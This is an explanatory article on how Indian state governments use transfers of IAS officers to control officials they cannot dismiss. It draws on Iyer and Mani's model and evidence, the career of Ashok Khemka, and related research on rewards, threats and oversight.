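# Political transfers of civil servants as a means of control

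## What is a transfer, and why are Indian officials moved so often?

A transfer is an order that moves a government official from one post to another, usually at the same rank and pay. Every large administration transfers officials to fill vacancies, such as those left by retirements and promotions. Many governments also rotate officials, moving them at intervals so that nobody becomes entrenched or corrupt in one place. A transfer is political when the person ordering it decides who goes where to influence what officials do. This matters most where politicians cannot dismiss career officials, because the choice of post is then one of the few parts of an official's working life that politicians can still change.

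Most of the evidence on the subject comes from India, and most of that concerns a single body, the Indian Administrative Service (IAS).

### A service that state politicians cannot dismiss

The Indian Administrative Service (IAS) is the top layer of India's bureaucracy and the successor to the Indian Civil Service, through which Britain administered the colony. It is small, with fewer than 5,000 officers in 2005. They hold the senior posts in districts, state departments, central ministries and state-owned companies. The best-known post is District Officer (also called Collector, District Magistrate or Deputy Commissioner), the officer in charge of a district. IAS officers usually reach it after five to ten years. The median district had 1.5 million people in 2001, according to *Traveling Agents*, a study of IAS careers between 1980 and 2004 by the economists Iyer and Mani. The District Officer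 keeps order, performs some judicial functions, organises relief after natural disasters and carries out development programmes, often with a budget of around $2 million.

Politicians have no role in choosing who joins. Most recruits enter through a highly competitive national examination run by an independent commission. The rest, at most a third of the officers in any state, are promoted from the state's civil service.

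After training, each examination recruit joins the "cadre" of one state, chosen by a fixed formula, and typically spends most of a career there. In the version that Iyer and Mani describe, administrators assigned recruits in order of rank, starting at the top. Recruits who asked for their home state might get it if the state needed officers and several quotas allowed it; everyone else went to the next available state in alphabetical order. The result was close to random, and neither politicians nor recruits could do much to change it. The central government has since rewritten the formula. ThePrint's *Centre overhauls cadre allocation policy for IAS, IPS, IFoS officers* (2026) describes the latest version, which applies from the 2026 examination. It sorts the states alphabetically into four groups and separates "insider" vacancies, for people who want their home state, from "outsider" vacancies,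 which administrators fill by roster. Under either version, a Chief Minister, the elected head of a state's government, has to work with the officers the formula supplies.

Nor can a Chief Minister dismiss IAS officers. Under Article 310 of the Constitution, they serve at the pleasure of the President, not the state government. Article 311 bars any authority subordinate to the appointing one from dismissing or removing an officer, and requires an inquiry before an officer is dismissed, removed or reduced in rank. Under the service's disciplinary code, *The All India Services (Discipline and Appeal) Rules, 1969*, only the central government can order dismissal, removal or compulsory retirement. A Chief Minister also has little control over pay, since independent Pay Commissions set salaries by rank and promotion in the early years follows length of service.

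The protection is incomplete, because a state government can still bring disciplinary charges, as Haryana did against an officer discussed below. The state government does not choose its IAS officers and cannot sack them, but it does control their postings day to day, meaning the job and place each officer is given.

### Who signs, and what a move can cost

The Chief Secretary, a state's most senior civil servant, signs its transfer orders and reports directly to the Chief Minister. Officers may ask for a particular post, but Iyer and Mani found that officers have very little power over whether they get it. Almost all moves are within the state, apart from some between the state and the central government.

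An officer can keep the same rank and pay in a transfer but still end up in a less desirable post. Iyer and Mani interviewed several IAS officers about which departments they considered more important, prestigious or desirable. Out of 50 departments, the officers picked nine: finance, home, urban development, industries, public works, irrigation, health, food and civil supplies, and the department that collects sales tax and excise. The researchers added every District Officer post and every post in the central government. The home department is prominent because it is responsible for law and order, finance because it controls every other department's budget, and sales tax because it gives officers access to a lot of state funds.

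A move from finance to youth affairs therefore leaves rank and salary unchanged, but most officers would still regard it as a demotion, and the Constitution does not protect them from it. By this classification, about two-fifths of all transfers moved an officer from an important post to an unimportant one or the reverse. The list is subjective, but that is appropriate here because a posting works as a reward or a penalty only if officers see it as one.

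Courts sometimes object to a posting even when the officer's rank has not changed. In November 2026 the High Court of Jharkhand held that it was arbitrary to keep a senior IAS officer as a Joint Secretary while officers from a later recruitment year served above him as Additional Secretaries (LiveLaw, *Posting Senior IAS Officer As Joint Secretary*, 2026).

A government can also remove an officer from a post without assigning another, which Indian administrations call "awaiting posting orders". Waje (2026), in *Raj IAS officer relieved of duties over purchase of 40 villas*, describes how Rajasthan did this in October 2026 to the official who had headed its industries department, after press allegations about property purchases. The government cited "administrative reasons", though the apparent cause was suspected misconduct. A minister who wanted to remove an obstinate but honest officer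 could issue the same order and give the same reason, and an outsider could not tell the two cases apart by reading it.

### Where rotation came from

Moving officials around is much older than Indian democracy. *Debates on Administrative Reform in India* (Ranganathan, 2022), a review of half a century of government inquiries into how the state was run, reports that the First Administrative Reforms Commission discussed the practice in its *Report on personnel administration* (1969). The commission traced periodic transfers to a wish to stop officials from building personal influence that could weaken that of the ruling power. Officers used to move every three to four years.

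On this account, rulers first rotated officials to protect themselves from them, though the public may well benefit too if officers without local ties are harder to bribe. Rotation was therefore a means of control from the start, and the later question is who has that control and what they use it for.

The commission called the transfer system "antiquated" because an independent government no longer needed "to be suspicious of its own employees". It also thought frequent moves harmed development work, which needs officers who stay close to the programmes and communities they serve. Officers who leave before they see results also get little satisfaction from their work. The commission proposed keeping periodic transfers for regulatory posts and making them an exception in posts that run development programmes. It presumably drew this distinction because regulators who stay too long may collude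 with the people they regulate, while the manager of an irrigation scheme needs time to learn how it works.

Governments did not take the advice. In 2008, almost forty years later, the Second Administrative Reforms Commission still described frequent transfers as one of the country's "most vexatious governance problems".

### How often officers move

Even under the British, officers moved much more often than every three to four years. Iyer and Mani cite the historian David Potter's finding that in 1936 two-thirds of District Officers had held their posts for less than a year. They also quote an account of a Colonel Tweedie, who between 1879 and 1885 served three times in Gwalior, twice in Baghdad and twice in Ajmer, and in between served in Jodhpur and took part in an invasion of Afghanistan. Elected Chief Ministers therefore inherited a system of frequent transfers. A high transfer rate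 alone is poor evidence that politicians use transfers to control officials, because showing that requires knowing which officers move and when.

Better data are available for the decades after 1980. Iyer and Mani collected the career histories of 2,802 officers who had entered by examination and served in 19 major states. In a given year, an officer had a 53% chance of being transferred. Officers stayed in a post for 16 months on average, and only 56% of District Officers stayed more than a year. The official recommendation at the time was three to five years.

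The 53% figure covers every case in which an officer started a new post during a calendar year, so it includes promotions and moves the officer wanted as well as unwelcome ones. It also counts two or three moves in the same year as one, which lowers the figure. An average stay of 16 months implies about 0.75 moves a year, noticeably more than 0.53, so some officers evidently moved more than once within a year.

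The Second Commission instead measured how long officers had been in their current posts. According to Ranganathan, it found that between 1986 and 2006, 48% to 60% of the whole service had been in post for less than a year, while the share with more than three years in post was consistently below 10%. This fits the other estimate, because if 53% of officers start a new post during a year, 53% will have been in post for less than twelve months when it ends. Both counts may come from the same government records, so their agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than independent confirmation.

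Both series stop in the mid-2000s, before the central government wrote a two-year minimum tenure into the service's rules in 2014. Large reshuffles have continued since then. On 17 August 2026, shortly before local elections, the government of Rajasthan moved 26 IAS officers and 53 members of the state's own service, according to The Pioneer's *Rajasthan govt transfers 26 IAS officers, 53 RAS officers in administrative overhaul* (2026). Prokerala's *Rajasthan* (2026) reports that within the week the government moved six more IAS officers, gave posts to three who had been awaiting posting orders, and cancelled the transfer of a state-service officer.

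Some transfers can happen simply because a post needs filling, without anyone wanting to reward or punish an official. IANS's *UP govt transfers 17 IAS Officers in major late-night administrative reshuffle* (2026) describes a round of transfers in Uttar Pradesh that August. The commissioner of the Moradabad division had been on loan from another state's cadre, and the loan ran out. The government moved the commissioner of Aligarh to Moradabad, then filled the Aligarh post with a judicial member of the state's Revenue Council, which left a vacancy there.

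Other moves are harder to interpret. On 28 October 2026 Telangana's Chief Secretary ordered the transfer of 12 senior officers, including Jayesh Ranjan, who went from urban development to the department for environment, forests, science and technology. A day earlier he had confirmed that he was seeking retirement about 11 months ahead of schedule, according to Prokerala's *Telangana transfers 12 IAS officers including Jayesh Ranjan* (2026). The move looks like a demotion, because urban development is on Iyer and Mani's list of important departments and the new one is not. The government's motive is not on record, though, and it may have simply wanted to replace an official in a major post whom it expected to leave.

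Indian officials move often for several reasons. The state inherited the practice, filling one vacancy creates others, and for most of the period no binding rule kept an officer in place. Politicians also transfer officials for their own reasons, as in the wave of transfers that tends to follow when a new Chief Minister takes office.

### Ashok Khemka's 57 postings

Ashok Khemka's career is an extreme case of frequent transfer. He joined the IAS in 1991, served in the northern state of Haryana, and retired on 30 April 2025 as perhaps the most transferred official in the state. ThePrint's *Ashok Khemka, whistleblower IAS officer transferred 57 times in 33 yrs, retires* counts 57 transfers, or one every seven months. The Week's *IAS officer Ashok Khemka superannuates* (2025) also gives the figure 57, but calls them "postings" in one place and "transfers" in another. It puts the interval at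 about six months, though 57 transfers over his career works out closer to one every seven.

Press counts of Ashok Khemka's transfers differ. When Haryana moved him to sports and youth affairs, The Quint ran the headline *‘Vested Interests Win,’ Says IAS Ashok Khemka After 46th Transfer*, while The Better India ran *Transferred for the 51st Time*. The higher number fits Scroll.in's count of 53 when he was moved to the archives department in November 2019, two transfers later. The total may be off by a few, but this hardly affects the comparison with his colleagues, because at the service's average of 16 months a post, a career as long as his would have meant about 25 postings.

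Khemka became famous in October 2012, when he was in charge of land consolidation and land registration in Haryana. He cancelled the mutation (a step in recording a change of ownership) of a 3.5-acre plot that one of Robert Vadra's companies had sold to the property developer DLF. Vadra is the son-in-law of Sonia Gandhi, then president of the Congress party, which governed Haryana at the time. In the popular account, Khemka cancelled the deal and the government transferred him for it.

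Khemka's transfer cannot have been a punishment for cancelling the mutation, because the transfer came first. According to The Hindu, which reported both sides at the time, he received the transfer order at 10 pm on 11 October. He stayed at his desk in protest, ordered the formal inquiry into Vadra's properties on the 12th and cancelled the mutation on the 15th.

It could still have been a response to what he was already doing, as Khemka claims. He told The Hindu that he had begun summoning records on a number of land deals, including Vadra's. By his account, on the morning of the 11th he argued with the head of a district that had failed to send data, then authorised a government computing agency in writing to collect it. The state government instead cited a High Court direction of 1 October and a request from Khemka himself, in a statement printed in full in NDTV's *IAS officer who cancelled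 Robert Vadra deal had asked for transfer* (2012). Khemka agreed that he had asked to give up one of his posts, that of Special Collector, which was below his rank, but said he had never asked to leave his main job. When a newspaper asked the Chief Secretary on 12 October about the allegation that the transfer was punitive, he did not mention the court and said, "Transfers and postings are the prerogative of the State government."

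That leaves the motive unproved. The omission counts somewhat against the government's explanation, and so does the breadth of the transfer, since by Khemka's account the court had told the state to relieve him of only the one post. His four-day refusal to leave also gave the government a grievance against him. In 2013 it charged him over the cancellation, and the next government, under the rival Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), dropped the charges, according to The News Minute's *Relief for Ashok Khemka, Congress govt's chargesheet dropped by BJP govt*. Government committees later cleared Vadra of wrongdoing in the land deal, according to ThePrint.

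The land case cannot explain the 57 transfers either, because The Hindu already counted 43 for Khemka in October 2012. He had been moved roughly once every six months up to then and, if the later totals are right, was moved about once every eleven months after he became famous. The later years stand out for the kind of post he held. The Week describes more than twelve years in departments considered "low profile", including four spells in archives, three of them under BJP-led governments, so a change of ruling party did not end these postings.

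In January 2023 he complained in writing to the Chief Secretary that his post in the science and technology department gave him no more than two or three hours of work a week, and that an officer of his rank should have at least 40. If his own estimate is roughly right, the state was paying a very senior official a full salary to do almost nothing, without breaking any rule about dismissal or rank. In December 2024, when he had five months left to serve, the state gave him the transport department, which is considered a significant post.

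Khemka's one clear victory came after he had retired and concerned a different decision. Officers need a central government clearance called empanelment before they can hold the top posts in Delhi, and his had stopped at a lower level because he had not served the required three years in central government. On 29 May 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court ruled this discriminatory because the government had waived the condition for at least 20 other officers, one of them junior to him. According to ThePrint's *A big win for Ashok Khemka* (2026), the ruling makes him eligible for the kinds of assignment that retired officials take up.

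## How can the power to move officials control people who cannot be fired?

Haryana's governments could not dismiss Ashok Khemka, but they could decide whether he ran the transport department or the state archives. A choice like that gives control over what officials do only under four conditions:

1. Posts differ in value to officials. If every job were equally attractive, a transfer would be neither a reward nor a penalty.
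2. The scheduler, meaning the person or body that decides who holds which post and when they leave it, has discretion. Under a lottery or a strict seniority rule, an official's next post would not depend on what the scheduler thought of the last decision.
3. The scheduler cares what officials decide. A personnel office that only wants to fill vacancies has the power but no use for it.
4. Officials care about their next post. Someone about to retire, or someone who enjoys the archives, has little to lose.

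Indian states plainly meet the first two. The other two concern what politicians and officials want, which varies from person to person.

### Iyer and Mani's model

In Iyer and Mani's small formal model, as in India, the politician's only power over officials is to assign them to posts. Officials get satisfaction only from important posts, and there are too few of those to go round.

The model has two parties, 0 and 1, and each official joins the service leaning towards one of them. In the first of three periods, junior officials try to get ahead either by becoming experts, which is easier for those with more initial ability, or by cultivating loyalty to the party they already favour. They end the period as one of three types: skilled, loyal to party 0 or loyal to party 1. In the second period, the politician in office assigns the posts. In the third, that politician may lose power, and a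 successor from the other party can then reassign everyone. The officials then retire.

The politician wants to control as much of the officials' output as possible. Iyer and Mani give the example of a district with money for seven new schools. An official loyal to the governing party will build all seven where the politician wants them. One loyal to the opposition may disagree about every site. A skilled official will build where the need is greatest, which will only sometimes be where the politician wants a school. In their model, the politician controls a share, *s*, of an official's output. This share is 1 for the party's own loyalists, 0 for the other party's loyalists, and between 0 and 1 for skilled officials. It can also represent corruption, as the share of public money that an official passes to the politician for private gain.

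Skilled officials produce more. In an important post, a loyal official of either party produces a fixed amount, y(loyal), while a skilled one produces that amount plus a bonus between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Nobody produces anything in an unimportant post. The politician therefore gives a skilled official an important post only if

*s* × y(skilled) ≥ y(loyal).

Suppose y(loyal) is 1 and *s* is 0.7 for skilled officials. The politician then ranks four officials like this:

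| Official | Output | Share controlled | Output controlled | Important post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, producing 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Loyal to the governing party | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, while posts last |
| Skilled, producing 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.98 | No, if a loyalist is available |
| Loyal to the other party | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The politician keeps the official who produces 1.5 and passes over the one who produces 1.4. Choosing the loyalist instead gives the politician 0.02 more in controlled output, while the public loses 0.4 in total output.

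The cut-off is 1 divided by 0.7, or about 1.43, so the politician passes over 43% of skilled officials. This share is sensitive to *s*. If *s* were 0.9, it would be 11%. If *s* were 0.5, the cut-off would be 2, which is the most that even the best skilled official produces, so practically none would get an important post.

When the other party takes power, the new politician moves the old party's loyalists out of important posts and puts their own loyalists in. Skilled officials in important posts stay because they are useful to either party. If the government stays in power, officials keep their posts.

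The argument so far assumes that the politician cares only about control. *Travelling Agents* (Iyer and Mani 2010), the working paper that preceded the published article, also lets the politician put some weight on total output, whoever benefits from it. A politician who cared only about total output would have no reason to prefer one party's loyalists to the other's, and a change of government would cause no transfers. If the politician cares about both, the results hold in a weaker form. With equal weight on control and output, the cut-off in the example falls from 1.43 to about 1.18, so the official producing 1.4 keeps the post.

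### What it costs the public

The table shows one harm, which is that a less productive official holds a post that a better one could have had. The other harm begins earlier, when junior officials decide what kind of official to become.

A hypothetical state has 200 officials, 100 leaning towards each of two parties, and 90 important posts. Seventy officials have invested in skill, and 65 are loyal to each party. When *s* is 0.7, 40 of the skilled officials clear the cut-off, and the governing party gives the other 50 posts to its own loyalists. If the parties are in power equally often, a junior who invests in skill can expect an important post 57% of the time, and one who invests in loyalty about 38%.

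If politicians cared only about output, all 70 skilled officials would have important posts. The remaining 20 posts would go to loyalists, giving each of the 130 a 15% chance of getting one. Skill would therefore raise an official's chance of an important post by 85 percentage points, instead of 19.

In the model, an official makes the effort to become skilled only if the expected gain outweighs it. The most able still will, since they find it easiest. Some less able officials would have done so for an advantage of 85 points but will not for 19. In the example, misallocating posts lowers total output from 125 to about 119 even if the number of skilled officials stays at 70. Output would fall further as fewer juniors chose to become skilled.

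The second harm can occur even if politicians transfer no one today, because junior officials see who holds the good posts and infer what it takes to get one.

### What the model leaves out

Iyer and Mani assume that the politician knows each official's type. They consider this realistic because at most a few hundred officers serve in a state at once, and each serves for decades. It is probably less realistic for a politician who has just taken office, or for officials early in their careers. If the politician were unsure, officials would have reason to feign loyalty, and the politician would have reason to try people out and move the disappointing ones. Transfers would then happen in the middle of a term as well as after a change of government.

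The model also assumes that transfers cause no disruption, although a newly arrived official has to learn the job. Iyer and Mani note that such disruption would reduce the number of transfers. And because all important posts in the model are equally productive, a politician never moves anyone from one important post to another. About three-fifths of IAS transfers were between posts of similar importance, so the model does not explain most transfers. Some of these may be routine, but others may matter a great deal to the officials, for instance because of where the new post is.

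The value of *s* is also somewhat suspect. If skilled officials served whichever party was in power as faithfully as its own loyalists did, *s* would be 1, every official would want to be skilled, and there would be no political transfers. Iyer and Mani say they set *s* below 1 because that fits the transfers they observed. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but a rise in transfers after a change of government then cannot count as independent evidence that *s* is below 1. The model's predictions about which officials move are more informative.

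### Changing the decision or changing the official

The most important simplification is that *s* is fixed once an official's type is settled, so a skilled official whom the politician is about to pass over cannot keep the post by giving in. The politician in the model therefore gains control only by replacing officials, not by frightening those already in place.

If officials could give way, a small concession would save some of them. An official who produces 1.4 and lets the politician have 70% of it is worth 0.98 to the politician, just short of the loyal official's 1. Raising the share to 72%, perhaps by building one more road in the right constituency, would bring that to 1.008, and the official would keep the post. In general, an official is safe once *s*, the politician's share, reaches y(loyal) divided by y(skilled). More capable officials can therefore refuse more, since someone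 producing 1.5 has to concede two-thirds of their output and someone producing 2 only half.

In this example, influencing the official harms the public less than replacing the official would. The state keeps someone who produces 1.4, though that person is slightly more biased. The comparison would not hold if the politician wanted something worse than a badly placed road.

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006), a study of how criminal groups and other interests put pressure on public officials, assumes that a group uses threats mainly to change an official's decisions. It adds that carrying out a threat may also remove the official and let a "better disposed" one take over. In 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign, under threat of kidnapping and murder. Two months later it had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned. A transfer is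 a far milder penalty, but it can also be used either to influence an official's decisions or to replace the official.

Dal Bó and colleagues also argue that threats make public office less attractive, so able people who can earn well elsewhere are less likely to apply. Iyer and Mani treat the pool of entrants as fixed and study how they use their abilities. If officials' treatment also affects who sits the entrance examination, the long-run damage could be larger than their model implies. However, an examination as competitive as that of the IAS probably still attracts more able candidates than it can admit.

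When a politician replaces an official, there is a transfer order, and decisions change after it. If the politician instead influences an official who stays in the post, the only visible change is in the decisions, such as where schools are built.

Whether an official gives way depends on how much refusing changes the chance of a good or bad posting. Suppose an official values the present post at 10 units more than the likely alternative, and refusing a request would raise the chance of an unwelcome transfer from 20% to 70%. The official would then lose 5 units on average by refusing, and so will agree to any request that does less than 5 units of harm through guilt, lost reputation or legal risk. If the chance of an unwelcome transfer was already 60%, the official would lose only 1 unit by refusing. A government that moves officials regardless of what they do therefore weakens its own threats.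 India's high transfer rate is compatible with strong control only if the unwelcome moves fall mostly on officials who refuse, or the welcome ones on those who agree.

### When postings are rewards and when they are threats

The way postings can be used for control also depends on whether officials want the same ones. *Bureaucrat Assignments as Instruments of Political Control*, a working paper by Agnihotri, Dasgupta and Kapur that ThePrint described, distinguishes two cases in its study of the officials who run India's local land offices. If officials all want the same posts, whoever assigns them can use those posts as "carrots", or prizes for officials to compete for. If their preferences differ, for instance because each wants to live near home, whoever assigns them can give officials the places they want and use the threat of moving them elsewhere as a "stick".

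Suppose a superior assigns ten officials to ten towns. If all ten want the capital, only one can have it. The other nine may work hard for their turn, but until then they have little to lose by being moved. If each wants a different home town, all ten can have their choice, and all ten then have a posting to lose. The second arrangement seems kinder to the officials, but it may also give the superior more control over them.

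Iyer and Mani cover only the first situation, because in their model officials agree on which posts are important and do not care where they live. Real officials have both shared and personal preferences. In *Making Moves Matter*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019) asked property tax inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan, which areas they would like to work in. Some areas were popular with many inspectors, but tastes varied a good deal, and many wanted to stay where they were.

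They then ran an experiment in which inspectors in randomly chosen groups would pick their next area in order of performance, the best performer first. An inspector whose favourite area nobody else wanted had little reason to try harder, since that area would still be free when the inspector's turn came. Inspectors with stronger incentives, judging by everyone's stated preferences and likely performance, raised their revenue more. This is good evidence that officials will work harder to get a posting they want, and that how hard they work depends on what their colleagues want.

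The rule also took away the scheduler's discretion. An inspector who preferred an area few others wanted was safe under it, because only another inspector who wanted that area could take it. A scheduler free to move people at will could threaten that inspector as easily as anyone else, perhaps more easily, since no other posting would make up for the loss.

The same post can be used both to reward officials and to threaten them. Officials outside the finance department want to work there, and those who get a job there can then be threatened with a transfer out. Unlike a bonus, which the recipient keeps, a post can be taken away.

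### Threats that nobody carries out

Threats have another advantage for whoever decides transfers, which is that they can be reused. A reward is used up each time somebody earns it, but a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so it remains available for the next person. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005) make this argument in general terms in *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect*. Their extreme example is a dictator who commands six billion people with a single bullet.

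Suppose ten officials would each lose 9 units by obeying an order and 10 by being transferred to a dead-end post. Their superior would need at least 90 units of rewards to secure everyone's obedience. Now suppose instead that there is only one dead-end post, and the superior will go through the officials in a known order and send the first who refuses there. The first official obeys, because 9 is less than 10. The second foresees this, knows that the post will still be open, and obeys too. The same reasoning applies to the other eight, so everyone obeys and the post stays empty.

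Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest find that threats lose their advantage when the people threatened can coordinate. If the ten refused as a group and compensated whoever was punished, they would lose 10 units between them instead of 90. Senior officials in an Indian state know each other well, which should help them coordinate. But they are also rivals for the same important posts, and one official's refusal may open up a vacancy for another.

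A minister who uses transfers as a threat also needs to know who has disobeyed. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2009) conclude in *Carrots versus sticks* that threats lose some of their advantage over rewards when the person making them is poorly informed, or when the people facing them differ from one another. A minister who cannot tell a District Officer who refused to clear a site from one who tried and failed will sometimes punish the wrong person. They also consider threats more dangerous than rewards when the person using them does not have the public's interests at heart, because people who comply under threat can end up worse off than if they had been asked to do nothing.

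The number of transfers is a poor measure of control, because a perfectly effective threat of punitive transfer never has to be carried out. A long series of punitive transfers suggests an official who will not give way. If any of Khemka's 57 postings were meant to change his behaviour, they do not seem to have succeeded, though they may have had more effect on colleagues who watched what happened to him.

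Students of the United States Congress ran into the same difficulty decades ago. Congress rarely investigated regulatory agencies and paid little attention to their budgets and appointments, so many observers thought the agencies were largely independent. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran replied that the same facts would fit an agency under firm control, since the more effective the "club behind the door" is, the less often anyone has to use it. These facts alone therefore cannot show whether Congress controls an agency.

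They therefore compared the cases the Federal Trade Commission chose to bring between 1964 and 1976 with the voting records of the senators on the subcommittee that oversaw it, as rated by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law on truth in lending, and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses.

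Almost the whole subcommittee changed after the 1976 election. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, and in 1979 Congress began holding hostile hearings, halting investigations and curbing the commission's powers. In Weingast and Moran's interpretation, Congress used these sanctions because its own wishes had changed faster than the agency could follow. The equivalent in an Indian state would be a wave of transfers after a new Chief Minister takes over, and researchers have looked there for political control.

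Someone already convinced that politicians are in control can abuse the argument by treating both frequent and rare punishment as proof. The political scientist Terry Moe made a related objection, summarised in adambrown.info's *Moe*, that theories of this kind show that Congress could control agencies, not that it does. He also criticised the evidence from the Federal Trade Commission. A state with few transfers may have independent officials, or officials who have learned what the Chief Minister wants and do it without being asked. Distinguishing between them requires examining their decisions and whether those decisions change when the person in charge of postings changes.

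## Do career records show that politicians transfer officials to control them?

Indian states change Chief Ministers often, so researchers can check whether officials move when the person in charge of postings changes. Between 1980 and 2004, the 19 states that Iyer and Mani studied held an election about once every five years but got a new Chief Minister about once every three. Only 54% of the new Chief Ministers took office after an election. Most of the rest took office because the governing party had replaced its leader or a coalition had collapsed.

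### Transfers after a change of Chief Minister

Iyer and Mani took their 2,802 career histories from a government website in late 2005, which gave them 54,798 observations, one per officer per year. They estimated how much the chance of a transfer rises in a year when the officer's state gets a new Chief Minister.

Their method uses fixed effects for officers and for years. The officer fixed effect removes anything constant about a person, such as a tendency to clash with ministers, so the comparison is between different years of the same career. The year fixed effect removes anything that affected the whole country in a given year. Suppose one state gets a new Chief Minister in a year when another does not. If officers in the first state move more than they usually do that year, and officers in the second do not, the method attributes the difference to the new Chief Minister.

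A new Chief Minister raises the chance of a transfer by 5.1 percentage points, from about 53% to about 58%. The margin of error puts the increase between roughly 2 and 8 points.

The estimate is fairly stable. It is 4.9 points after allowing for election timing, and 4.6 after also allowing for the state's income, crime and riots, for which the data cover only 1991 to 2003. Nearly all of the increase consists of lateral moves rather than promotions, so it does not just reflect new Chief Ministers arriving in years when many officers were due for promotion. The website listed only officers still serving, so about a quarter of those recruited before 1979 are missing, but leaving out everyone recruited before 1979 gives almost the same figure.

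Iyer and Mani found that most of the additional transfers came in the first four months after a new Chief Minister took over. This timing suggests that the change of Chief Minister led to the transfers. If a breakdown of order in the state had caused both, transfers should have started rising before the old Chief Minister left.

### Before or after the vote

IAS officers also run elections. They oversee the voter rolls, enforce campaign rules, arrange security and sign off the results, so a Chief Minister who feared losing would have a reason to replace uncooperative officers before polling day. Iyer and Mani (2007), in *Is There a Political Cycle in Bureaucrat Assignments?*, looked for such transfers in monthly data on 4,149 officers, including those promoted from the state services.

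The study found no rise in transfers before elections. In the month after an election, the chance of a transfer was 2.7 percentage points higher than the usual 4.9% a month, an increase of more than half. The annual figures understate the effect of a new government because they spread this short burst of transfers over a whole year.

In January 1998 the Election Commission, which supervises Indian elections, banned transfers of officials connected with an election from the day it is announced, usually two months before the vote. Iyer and Mani found no statistically robust effect of the ban, presumably because there had been few such transfers to prevent. The post-election increase in transfers was about three times as large after 1998 as before. The ban could have caused some of that change if governments delayed routine transfers until after the vote.

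Postponed transfers cannot explain the whole effect, though. Few personnel departments can have planned transfers around the unexpected collapse of a coalition, yet Chief Ministers who took office without an election still raised the yearly chance of a transfer by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for those who took office after one.

It is less clear whether the party or the person matters more. In the later study, a new Chief Minister from a new party raised the probability of a transfer by 7.6 percentage points and one from the same party by 3.7, but the difference could be due to chance. The 2007 paper compared the two directly for election years and found that the change of Chief Minister mattered, not the change of party. Iyer and Mani's model, in which officials are loyal to parties, is evidently too simple. Some officials are loyal to a particular politician, and a successor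 from the same party may still want them gone.

### Which officers move and which get the good posts

A new government might move officials for many reasons, so who moves is more informative than how many. Iyer and Mani measured ability by an officer's rank among the year's recruits after the examination and initial training. Officers in the top 20 were 2.2 percentage points less likely than others to be moved by a new Chief Minister. Among officers serving outside their home state, a new Chief Minister raised the chance of a transfer by 1.8 points for the top 20 and 4.0 points for the rest. Almost all the difference came from moves between important and unimportant posts, as we would expect if skilled officials are useful to both parties and only loyalists are moved between such posts.

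This result is weaker than the first. When Iyer and Mani set the cutoff at the top 10 officers instead of the top 20, the estimate was similar but only marginally significant, and for the top 30 it was half the size and could have been zero. Another possible explanation is that highly ranked officers are more likely to qualify for senior posts in the central government, where a new Chief Minister cannot move them.

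The same calculations show that officers serving in their home state were about 4 points more exposed to a change of Chief Minister than outsiders of the same rank. Home-state officers are more likely to have local political ties, and *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance* (Xu, Bertrand and Burgess, 2018) found that they have a reputation for giving in more easily to improper political pressure. If some owe their posts to those ties, they have more to lose when the government changes.

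The evidence on caste is the most direct sign of favouritism. In the 1990s most parties in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, appealed to particular castes, the hereditary groups into which Hindu society is divided. Iyer and Mani matched each party with its base, such as the BJP with the upper castes and the Bahujan Samaj Party with the Scheduled Castes, at the bottom of the hierarchy. They then identified the castes of about 80% of the directly recruited officers in Uttar Pradesh and in Uttarakhand, which was part of Uttar Pradesh until 2000.

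Officers were nearly 7 percentage points more likely to hold an important post when their caste matched the base of the Chief Minister's party. The comparison is again between different years of the same officer's career, this time under different Chief Ministers, so talent, education and ambition cannot explain the difference. Still, shared caste is a stand-in for loyalty, and these Chief Ministers may have favoured their supporters' castes without expecting anything in return. The effect may well have been weaker in other states, since Uttar Pradesh is where one would most expect to find it.

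These results depend on officers' own view of which posts are important. A department's budget would have been a poor measure of importance. Education, for example, takes up to a fifth of state spending, but officers do not consider it prestigious, probably because most of the money is committed to teachers' salaries and they have little say in how it is spent.

Over their whole careers, officers from the top 20 spent no more of their time in important posts than lower-ranked officers did. Iyer and Mani take this as confirmation that loyalty is an alternative route to success, but it fits their model less well than they suggest. In the model, officials work to become skilled only because it improves their chance of an important post, so skilled officials should spend somewhat more of their time in such posts.

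Examination rank may be a poor guide to who becomes skilled, but it does predict some things it should. Officers who ranked in the top 20 did about two weeks more training abroad (the average was 16 weeks) and were 14 percentage points more likely to qualify for senior central posts. Perhaps they wanted rewards that a list of departments does not capture, such as a career less dependent on who wins the next election.

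### A test using District Officers

A new boss often brings in a team that works well together, and might also move people around to find out who is good at what. Either practice would produce a burst of transfers after a change of Chief Minister, without necessarily harming the public. Iyer and Mani tried to separate these explanations from political control by studying District Officers in 356 districts between 1985 and 2004.

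A district usually contains about ten state constituencies, each with its own legislator. If those legislators belong to the Chief Minister's party, they can look after the Chief Minister's interests whether or not the District Officer is loyal. If none of them does, the District Officer is the Chief Minister's only means of control in the district, so the Chief Minister has more reason to install someone reliable. The legislators' party should not matter if Chief Ministers transfer officers only to assemble a preferred team or to match officers to posts better.

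The party of the local legislators mattered a good deal. The table shows by how many percentage points the yearly chance of a new District Officer rises when a new Chief Minister takes over. The usual chance is about 52%.

| Local legislators from the new Chief Minister's party | Any new Chief Minister | From a different party than the last one | From the same party as the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
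| None | 13.8 | 23.2 | 4.9 |
| All | 3.7 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

The 3.7 figure is not statistically different from zero. A new Chief Minister with no allies among the local legislators is therefore much more likely to replace the District Officer, while one whose party holds every seat may not behave differently from a Chief Minister who has been in office for years. The share of incumbent legislators who had just lost their seats made no difference, so the pattern is not simply a result of voters rejecting incumbents.

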